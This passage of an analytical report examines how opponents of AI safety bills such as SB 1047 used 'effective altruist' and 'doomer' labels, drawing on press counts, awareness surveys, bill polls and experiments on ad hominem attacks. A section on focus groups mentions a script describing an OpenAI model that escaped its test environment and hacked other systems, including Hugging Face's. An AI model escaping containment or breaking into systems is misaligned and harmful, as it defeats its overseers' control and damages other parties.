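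| Report | Effective altruism | "Doomer" | Names Center for AI Safety | Names Musk as a supporter | Mentions industry lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Brice, Fortune | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CALÓ News | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Courthouse News | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Engadget | No | No | Yes | No | No |
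| KQED | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Los Angeles Times | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MPR News | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SiliconANGLE | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Verge | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Washington Examiner | No | No | No | No | No |
| West Hawaii Today | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| White and Korte, Politico | Once, in the reporters' own voice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

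The count covers only 14 reports, which are not a random sample. It leaves out the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, which have more room for background and more readers in government than most of the outlets listed. Even if the sample had been random, finding no use of "doomer" in 14 reports would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 19% of all reports using the word. But many local outlets reprint Associated Press and NPR stories, so weighting the count by readers would probably make the labels even less prominent.

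Timing is a bigger limitation, because reporters on the day of a veto work mainly from the governor's message and the reply from the bill's author, neither of which mentioned effective altruism. Longer articles over the summer had more space for the dispute about the bill's backers. Goldman's report, for example, quoted Garry Tan's jibe about "EA" while legislators were still considering the bill. A count of coverage from July and August would be a better guide to what legislators read before they voted.

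### The policy press

A Politico technology policy newsletter gave effective altruism much more attention three days after the veto. In *What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate*, Robertson (2024) explains what the movement is and how its members came to focus on the long-term risks of AI. He writes that they had "made steady inroads in Washington", and that a turn towards regulating AI's present-day uses would be another "unwelcome blow" to them.

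Robertson treats the veto as bad news for effective altruists, but he does not suggest that Newsom vetoed the bill because of them. He also quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, who thought the movement was "on a back foot" but could recover. Hammond regretted the veto because he feared it would lead to harsher regulation. He knew who backed the bill and evidently did not see their involvement as a reason to reject it.

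In October 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, was paying for AI policy fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Opponents of the bill could therefore draw on mainstream reporting when they complained about effective altruists' influence in politics. Politico's familiarity with the subject may explain why its reporters were the only ones in the count to use the term. Such articles have few readers, but many of them write laws or lobby lawmakers.

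### Technology outlets and investors

The technology sector was more receptive to the attacks. Pirate Wires ran at least three pieces on SB 1047 in the six weeks before the legislature's final votes. In the first, Brandon Gorrell made the allegation about Dan Hendrycks's company. The second, by Gorrell and Riley Nork, covered criticism of the bill from academics and politicians. The third was Ball's essay on Wiener and the effective altruists. Two of the three headlines were about the people behind the bill.

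A From the New World post published after the veto also began with the bill's backers. The second point in its summary was that the Center for AI Safety had ties to effective altruist donors, and the post quoted a journalist's report that Hendrycks put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 80%. But its longest argument was about liability. The writer objected that SB 1047 would hold a company responsible for what strangers did with modified versions of its models, and compared this to punishing a carmaker because someone mounted a machine gun on a car.

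Besides linking SB 1047 to effective altruism, opponents tried to present it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" who wanted to crush progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's writer was delighted when Musk endorsed the bill, because nobody could plausibly describe him that way. Some readers in Silicon Valley may therefore have disliked the bill's backers for being Democrats from Sacramento, a much older complaint than the one about effective altruism.

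Investors' reactions to the veto were more polite. White and Korte report that the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised Newsom's leadership, Ron Conway promised to help him design a "responsible" framework, and Tan said he was grateful. No one mentioned effective altruism in the reactions White and Korte describe. The opponents had won by then and wanted to influence whatever came next, so they had little reason to insult the losing side.

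Nearly everyone who repeated the attacks already opposed the bill or this kind of regulation. Tan's Y Combinator, OpenAI and the writer of From the New World all opposed SB 1047, and Ball objected to its content as well as its backers. Gorrell's opinion of the bill before July 2024 is less clear, though the summary of his August piece calls the bill's rules "ambiguous". The attacks gave these people another argument against a bill they already disliked, so their use of the attacks is not evidence that anyone was persuaded.

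Musk is an exception to the idea that people judge a bill by its author, because he supported Wiener's bill after calling Wiener an "utter scumbag". Anthropic also moved towards the bill after it was amended. No person or company is known to have supported one of these bills and then withdrawn because of who was behind it. The bill's opponents would have had good reason to publicise such a convert, though the convert might have kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. The critics they did promote, Li, Ng and Pelosi, all objected to the bill's content.

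By the end of the dispute, there may have been few people left to persuade. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, and that people who didn't support it could expect to be less welcome there. If he was right, supporters were also dividing people into camps, and a technology worker who read that the bill was an effective altruist project would usually have known already which camp they were in.

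The attacks could still have helped opponents to organise. An investor who is mildly against a bill may write a letter or hire a lobbyist once they believe a wealthy movement is behind it. White and Korte describe a surge of criticism from technology workers on social media. They also describe a July event at Y Combinator where start-up founders questioned Wiener, and where Ng made a surprise appearance to condemn the bill. But the complaints they report from the event were about the bill itself, and its $100 million threshold and new legal duties would have been enough on their own to alarm the founders.

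The effective altruist label may fit later campaigns less well. After the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that some of the bill's supporters seemed to be threatening to ally with unions and technology ethics campaigners and push for much broader laws, a prospect he disliked. Unions already supported SB 1047, and if more of them joined later campaigns, a smaller share of the backers could be described as effective altruists.

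### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks repeated the attack from the White House. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and in November he said that a campaign had produced Americans' distrust of AI. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

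The earlier attacks gave people a reason to distrust a bill. Politicians who believed Sacks had a reason to ignore their own polls, because they could conclude that voters' support for regulation was shallow and would fade once the donors stopped paying.

Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with AI catastrophe. She has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By her estimate, these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest giver. She concludes that the movement is "top down", not grassroots.

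From the New World, an opponent's newsletter, had named three of the same four donors about 13 months earlier, in its post on the veto. That does not mean Sacks, a presidential adviser, took the names from there. So much of the money for work on AI risk comes from these few donors that anyone who looked into the funding would find their names.

Weiss-Blatt's research is about who funds the organisations. Sacks also needed to show that the money changed public opinion, and his evidence for that was weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in their press, politics, recent economic growth and much else, so the 44-point gap is very weak evidence of the effect of a few American donors. Better evidence would be a fall in Americans' trust after the spending, or greater distrust among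 people who had seen the donors' material than among similar people who had not.

The $1 billion is also a poor measure of propaganda because it includes research on existential risk as well as advocacy. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has taken a more technical approach than some other groups and funded research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Center for AI Safety, the main target of the attacks in 2024, come to about 1% of the $1 billion.

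Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human welfare, that AI also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. It described its work as nonpartisan. It answered the charge of spreading gloom but did not dispute that it was the largest donor.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, made a better argument. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". People worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had created the public's distrust, we would expect the public to share the donors' main concern.

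Later events fit Adelstein's account better than Sacks's. The 2026 ballot measures were about data centres, which have little to do with extinction. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points to another source of concern, the suicide of a 16-year-old after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which could make parents anxious without any influence from Moskovitz. The boy's family is suing OpenAI, which says that he misused the product. Sacks could still answer that years of warnings had made people suspicious of AI in general, and that they then directed that suspicion at whatever affected them most closely. Adelstein is also a committed member of the movement and cited no survey.

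Like the opponents of SB 1047, Sacks opposed AI regulation before he made the accusation. Roytburg describes him as a long-standing advocate of leaving the industry alone, with close ties to venture capital investors. Weiss-Blatt's research may have given him a useful argument, but it can't have turned him against AI rules.

### Congress and the executive order

In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress put a ban on state AI laws into their budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The vote shows that support for a ban was weak in the Senate, although the 99 probably included some senators who liked the ban but could see it had lost. The vote came four months before Sacks described the "Doomer Industrial Complex", so it cannot show how senators responded to his claim.

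By then, opponents of state AI laws had been calling the backers of AI safety bills "doomers" and "effective altruists" for at least a year. Those attacks may have had some effect in Silicon Valley, but they had not produced a Senate majority for blocking such bills.

Republicans next tried to add a ten-year ban to the annual defence bill, according to The New Republic. That also failed, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for the ban. Sacks made his claim between the July vote and this second failure, which allows a loose before-and-after comparison, and the ban failed both times. But the second attempt involved a different bill and never reached a separate Senate vote like the one in July, so the claim might have won over a few members without anyone outside Congress being able to tell.

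President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and it did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act a week later or Pritzker from signing SB 315 the following July.

The order is the closest anyone who used these attacks came to getting the policy they wanted from government. But other causes are enough to explain it. Republicans had been trying to override state AI laws since June, the technology industry had complained for years about a patchwork of state rules, and Trump had appointed an adviser who agreed. If the order would have come anyway, Sacks's accusation only added another public justification. Drafts and internal memos could show that it did more. For example, a memo advising the president to disregard public opinion because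 donors had manufactured it would be strong evidence that the claim influenced policy.

### A small audience with power

An attack that gets little news coverage can still influence a veto or an executive order, because it only has to persuade one person rather than the dozens of senators needed for a majority. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like SB 1047 could depend on the last person to call him. A caller who had just read Pirate Wires could have repeated its claims to him without any reporter knowing, and the count of veto-day coverage would miss such an effect.

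The attack could change a decision only if it reached a powerful person who was undecided. Sacks was close to the president, but he and most of the investors who repeated the attack already wanted fewer rules. Newsom in September 2024 is the best candidate for such a person, but there is no testimony that anyone made the argument to him.

Newsom eventually used the word himself, telling Axios in *Newsom on AI "doomers," Trump and being called "slick"* (2026), "I'm not a 'doomer.' I can't live like that." He was rejecting the belief that AI would bring an apocalypse, and he added that he believed in guardrails. Yet six months earlier he had signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk of the kind that people labeled "doomers" had asked for.

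## What the public recognises, and what experiments show about attacks on motives

Opponents of AI safety bills called the bills' backers "effective altruists" more often in front of reporters and investors than in front of voters. Surveys suggest they had good reason, since very few Americans know what the phrase means, although many more say they do.

### Claimed and checked awareness

The most careful measurements come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. For *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, it surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022 and asked which terms on a list they had heard of. The list included "effective altruism" and 19 unrelated terms, some of them very obscure, such as "gastronomic realism".

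Anyone who chose effective altruism then rated their understanding of it and explained it in their own words. The researchers read each explanation. To pass the strict check, people had to mention something specific, such as using evidence to get the most good out of charitable donations, that showed they had almost certainly come across the movement. The looser check also accepted vaguer answers that probably showed some familiarity.

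About 19% of respondents claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 6.7% passed the looser check and 2.6% the strict one. Even 2.6% may be too high. About 10% of those who passed the strict check also claimed to have heard of gastronomic realism, compared with under 3% of the whole sample, so some of them had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Both checks would also miss someone who dimly remembers reading something bad about effective altruists and might still react to the name.

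Rethink Priorities later started a regular survey called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* covers 4,890 adults questioned between July and September 2024, and a second wave covers about 5,600 more questioned between February and April 2025. In both waves, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

YouGov, a commercial pollster, asked people whether they were familiar with effective altruism. In *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), shortly after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, 28% said yes. In YouGov (2023), as his trial began, 22% did. YouGov did not ask anyone to explain the term, so its results are comparable only with the other surveys' figures for claimed awareness.

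| Survey | Claimed awareness | Looser check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, November 2022 | 28% | None made | None made |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| YouGov, October 2023 | 22% | None made | None made |
| Rethink Priorities, July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

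The fall in checked awareness since 2022 may not be real, because the checks changed. In 2022, everyone who chose the term had to explain it, while Pulse asked for an explanation only from people who said they had at least a basic understanding of it.

Rethink Priorities is not a neutral pollster. It based its 2022 questions on ones it had designed for research with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its staff refer to the movement's recruitment as "our outreach". They might like to find that people who know the movement approve of it. They have less reason to want to find low awareness, because the movement has spent years trying to become better known. Readers still have to trust the staff's judgement about which explanations passed, and no outside pollster seems to have repeated the checks.

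### Before and after the veto

The two Pulse waves give a rough test of whether the dispute over SB 1047 made the label better known. The first ran during the dispute, and the second began about four months after Newsom's veto. If the attacks had taught many Americans what an effective altruist was, awareness should have risen between them, but both claimed and checked awareness stayed the same.

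The first wave is an imperfect baseline because Pirate Wires had already attacked Dan Hendrycks in July 2024, when the interviews began. The October 2023 survey is a better baseline because Wiener had not yet introduced the bill. Awareness was also no higher in 2025 than in 2023, though the questions may have differed slightly.

With samples of this size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a national rise in checked awareness from 1.5% to about 2.2%. The surveys therefore rule out a large national effect, but they could easily have missed a change confined to California. The state has roughly an eighth of the country's adults, so even if awareness there had doubled from 1.5% to 3%, the national figure would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

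Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a 2026 wave of its Pulse survey. David Sacks's complaint about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the advertisements against Alex Bores both came after the latest wave, so awareness may have risen since.

There also seems to be no published poll on the word "doomer". Awareness of effective altruism is a poor guide to how people would react to "doomer", because someone who has never heard the word can guess that it is an insult for a pessimist, whereas "effective altruist" sounds like a compliment.

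### Who knows the term and what they think of it

Awareness differed widely by education. In the 2022 survey, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree passed the looser check, compared with 9.2% of college graduates and 3.7% of people whose education ended with high school. In both Pulse waves, awareness also rose with household income. In the second wave, men were two to three times as likely as women to know of the movement. YouGov's 2023 poll found a similar pattern by education, with 30% of people with a postgraduate degree and 33% of other college graduates saying they were familiar with the movement.

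*Pulse 2024* predicts much higher awareness of effective altruism among young people in Silicon Valley, and other work by the same researchers suggests that it could average more than 10% at elite universities. Legislators' aides, political reporters and investors often come from these groups. The attacks on effective altruists could therefore have been familiar in a governor's office but meant nothing to most voters.

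Most people who know the movement like it. In the first Pulse wave, 51% of those who passed the strict check felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. Among everyone who passed at least the looser check, the figures were 70% and 22%. In the second wave, 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the check. Only 39 people in the first wave passed the strict check, and 34 more passed only the looser one, so the apparent improvement among those who passed the strict check could easily be chance. But there is no sign that people who knew the movement liked it less after the dispute over SB 1047.

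Bankman-Fried has probably hurt effective altruism more than its critics' essays have. Nine people in the first wave mentioned him or FTX when they explained effective altruism. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of the negative respondents. Among people in the second wave who passed the strict check, the movement's average rating was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who had not. The scandal may have caused that gap, but people who follow financial news may also differ from others in ways that affect their opinion of the movement.

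Rethink Priorities read a short description of effective altruism to people who said they had never heard of it. The share who responded positively fell from 64% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, with the largest drop among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The attacks are unlikely to have caused this, because these people said they didn't know of the movement and the share who responded negatively also fell, from 9% to 7%, while the share with no opinion rose.

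YouGov likewise found in 2023 that 67% of respondents approved of effective altruism after they were given a definition. An attacker who explained the term fairly would probably help the movement.

Bankman-Fried's name is more useful to an attacker. About 20% of Americans claimed to have heard of him in early 2025. Most of them probably do know who he is, because only about 2% claimed to know an invented person whom Rethink Priorities tested in the 2024 wave. Only 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy. Leading the Future's strategists had good reason to build their mailer against Bores around Bankman-Fried and leave out the movement's name.

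Invoking Sam Bankman-Fried's name may be becoming less effective. About half of Americans told YouGov in October 2023 that they had heard of his trial, and awareness of both him and FTX fell by two or three points between the two Pulse waves. Critics of the AI industry have a more lasting target in OpenAI, which 62% of Americans in the Pulse survey had heard of, up seven points in about half a year.

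### Polls on SB 1047

Most polls on SB 1047 came from groups with a position on the bill. The polls' results differed widely, mainly because their questions described the bill differently.

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support for the bill in May. The question summarised the bill as requiring companies to test powerful systems before release and to add reasonable safeguards if a system could help cause a catastrophe, such as a shutdown of the power grid. The summary included no argument against the bill. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the poll.

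*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found 28% support for SB 1047 and 46% opposition in August. The pollster first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. In the question about the bill, the pollster then told them that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the poll, told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill. But the bill's spending thresholds meant that few small start-ups would have faced any fine.

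The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four polls. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), in July, gave arguments from both sides and found 59% in favour and 20% against. AIPI's *Poll* followed on 4 and 5 August, and a third came out in late August. After complaints about AIPI's earlier surveys, Ball helped to write the fourth, September's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

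Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The group had co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll, and its announcement does not include the question respondents were asked.

| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Who paid for or promoted it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
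| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | AIPI | 65% | Not given |
| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | AIPI | 70% | Not given |
| YouGov, national | 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 80% | Not given |
| AIPI, with Ball | 13–14 September | AIPI | 62% | 25% |

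The 49-point gap between the highest and lowest California poll results shows that few people had a settled opinion of SB 1047. Voters without a settled opinion might well have responded to an attack on the bill's backers, but they also responded strongly to descriptions of what it would do. The Chamber's pollster evidently wanted a question that would turn people against the bill, and he chose to mention fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs.

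AIPI's July question came closest to including a motive attack, because it mentioned that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". A majority still supported the bill. In the September poll, the question that Ball helped write left out that accusation and presented the opponents' case as a worry about open-source AI and the concentration of power. Opposition was slightly higher than in July, but too much else had changed for this to show which argument worked better.

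Ball could have asked for a sentence about effective altruists in the September poll, but the opponents' case as AIPI reports it contains none despite his August essay. He may have thought the point was unsuitable for a balanced question or would mean nothing to respondents.

The September poll also tested the effect of naming supporters and critics. It listed Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union among the supporters, and Nancy Pelosi and many start-ups and investors among the critics. With those names, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. When the pollster gave only arguments, the split was 54% to 28%. The names may have reduced the supporters' share by a few points, but the arguments in the two questions also differed. The list did not include effective altruists or the Center for AI Safety, so the poll did not test the association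 that critics had tried hardest to create.

Support for SB 1047 in AIPI's first three polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% late that month, while Pirate Wires, From the New World and others were attacking the bill's backers. The comparison is rough, though the July and late August surveys opened with the same description of the bill. AIPI is an advocacy group, so its polls are not the best evidence, but they show no sign that the attacks were turning Californians against the bill.

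People in the technology industry were the most likely to hear the attacks. In July, before the Pirate Wires articles, AIPI's *New Poll* found that 64% of Californian voters who worked in the industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. AIPI questioned only 1,000 people, so this group was probably small. If AIPI had asked the question again in September, the answers would have shown whether the attacks had changed minds in the industry.

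Voters' support did not put much pressure on legislators. When voters were asked in July about a representative who backed SB 1047, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference.

### Support for AI rules since 2024

Support for regulating AI remained high after two years of attacks on the people asking for it. In August 2024 KQED cited a Pew Research Center poll in which 67% of Americans who had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Neither pollster was promoting a bill, but their questions differ too much to show a trend.

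The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, polled the California district of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It reports that 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic risk from AI. "Weaken" is the group's word for what he was doing, and if the poll question used it, the wording would have made people more likely to disagree with him.

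Many people support rules for AI, but the issue is a low priority for them. Fortune (2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It also reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, though it was rising faster than any other issue. Few voters who rank AI so low would study a dispute over who funds an AI bill. This indifference could help an attacker, because people who know little about a bill may judge it by a single unpleasant fact about its supporters.

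Many Americans share some of the beliefs that "doomer" is meant to ridicule. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 wave, found that of three views of AI, people agreed most with the view that it could seriously endanger humanity and needs oversight, regulation or even a pause. They gave some support to the view that present harms such as bias and loss of privacy deserve more attention, and they tended to reject developing AI as fast as possible. But 60% said they worried little about AI from day to day, and respondents rated AI risk as less important than causes such as cancer research. Calling a bill's sponsor a doomer therefore risks insulting a belief that many voters hold, though most of them don't hold it with much passion.

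Focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest that voters can support safety rules without fearing a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script as they heard it. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they feared a future disaster. If other voters are like them, an opponent could persuade people that a bill's backers are alarmists without greatly reducing support for the bill.

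The focus groups also showed how much the source of a warning can matter. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants were then much more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Accusing someone of bad motives does more damage when listeners have to take that person's word for a danger than when they can judge an event for themselves.

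Engagious does not say who paid for the research, and its account of the scripts contains no attack on the motives of people who want AI rules. Focus groups also involve too few people to measure the size of an effect.

### Experiments on attacks against people

Attacks on a person's honesty can work even when the audience has never heard of that person. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 439 college students and one with 199 adults. Participants read scientific claims, each with a criticism of the evidence for it, an attack on the scientist who had made it, or both, and then recorded their attitude to the claim.

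Attacking the scientists may have lowered belief in the claims as much as criticising the evidence did. If the same were true of AI bills, a paragraph about Dan Hendrycks's shares could have hurt SB 1047 as much as one about liability.

The effect on a bill may be weaker, for two reasons. First, readers who cannot check a scientific claim have to rely on the scientist's honesty, so evidence of dishonesty is a good reason to doubt the claim. Voters can judge for themselves whether a bill should require companies to test their products. Second, participants in the experiments answered soon after reading the attack and saw no reply to it. In a campaign, supporters reply within hours, and voters may not cast a ballot for months.

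Research on negative campaigning points to smaller effects. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner pooled the studies available in 2007 and found no reliable evidence that attacking an opponent wins votes, although people tend to remember attacks well. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people. The advertisements had small average effects on vote choice, and attacks did not work noticeably better than praise. But presidential candidates are unusually well known. Attacks may have more effect on voters who know nothing about a state assemblyman or an AI bill, because those voters have fewer existing opinions.

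No published experiment seems to have tested a motive attack on an AI bill. A researcher would need to describe the same bill to several randomly chosen groups, telling one that effective altruists wrote it, another that billionaires paid for the campaign, and a third that it would hurt start-ups. A fourth group would hear no criticism and serve as the baseline.

### How much an unfamiliar label can change

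Without such an experiment, awareness figures can at least put an upper limit on the label's effect. The change in overall support is the share of people who recognise the label multiplied by the change in support among them. If 2% of voters recognise "effective altruist", and support for a bill falls by 10 points among them when they learn that effective altruists are behind it, overall support falls by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points.

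Even a much stronger reaction would barely change support. If 2% of SB 1047's supporters in AIPI's September poll had recognised the label and all of them had abandoned the bill, support would have fallen from 62% to about 61%. Ordinary polls could not detect a change of 0.2 points, because detecting one reliably would require questioning roughly 900,000 people in each group.

The label could matter more in places like central Manhattan, where voters are unusually well educated. If 10% of Democratic primary voters there recognised it, as at some elite universities, a 10-point fall in Bores's support among them would have lowered his overall vote share by one point. Even if all the voters he lost had switched to Micah Lasher, the margin would have changed by only two points, and Bores lost by four. The polls that Transformer reported from that race measured support for the candidates, so they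 can't show whether the label reduced his support.

This limit applies only to people who must recognise the label for it to affect them. An advertisement can also say that billionaires are paying for a campaign, which anyone can understand. In YouGov's October 2023 poll, 76% of Americans thought billionaires were more likely than other people to have political influence, up from 66% eleven months earlier. The table compares several versions of the attack, using invented figures for how strongly people would react.

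| What voters need to recognise | Share of voters | Fall in support among them | Fall in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism, after a check | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Effective altruism, by their own claim | 12% | 10 points | 1.2 points |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Nothing beyond the word "billionaires" | 100% | 2 points | 2 points |

A mild reaction to billionaires among all voters would therefore do ten times as much damage as a strong reaction to effective altruists among the few who know the term. A complaint about money could still work even though few voters know of effective altruism. Low public awareness also does not limit how a governor or a party leader might react.

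The complaint about billionaires is also easy to turn against the people who make it, as Bores's supporters did in Manhattan. In a May 2024 poll by David Binder Research, two-thirds of Californian voters said they did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety, and voters could recognise those companies without explanation.
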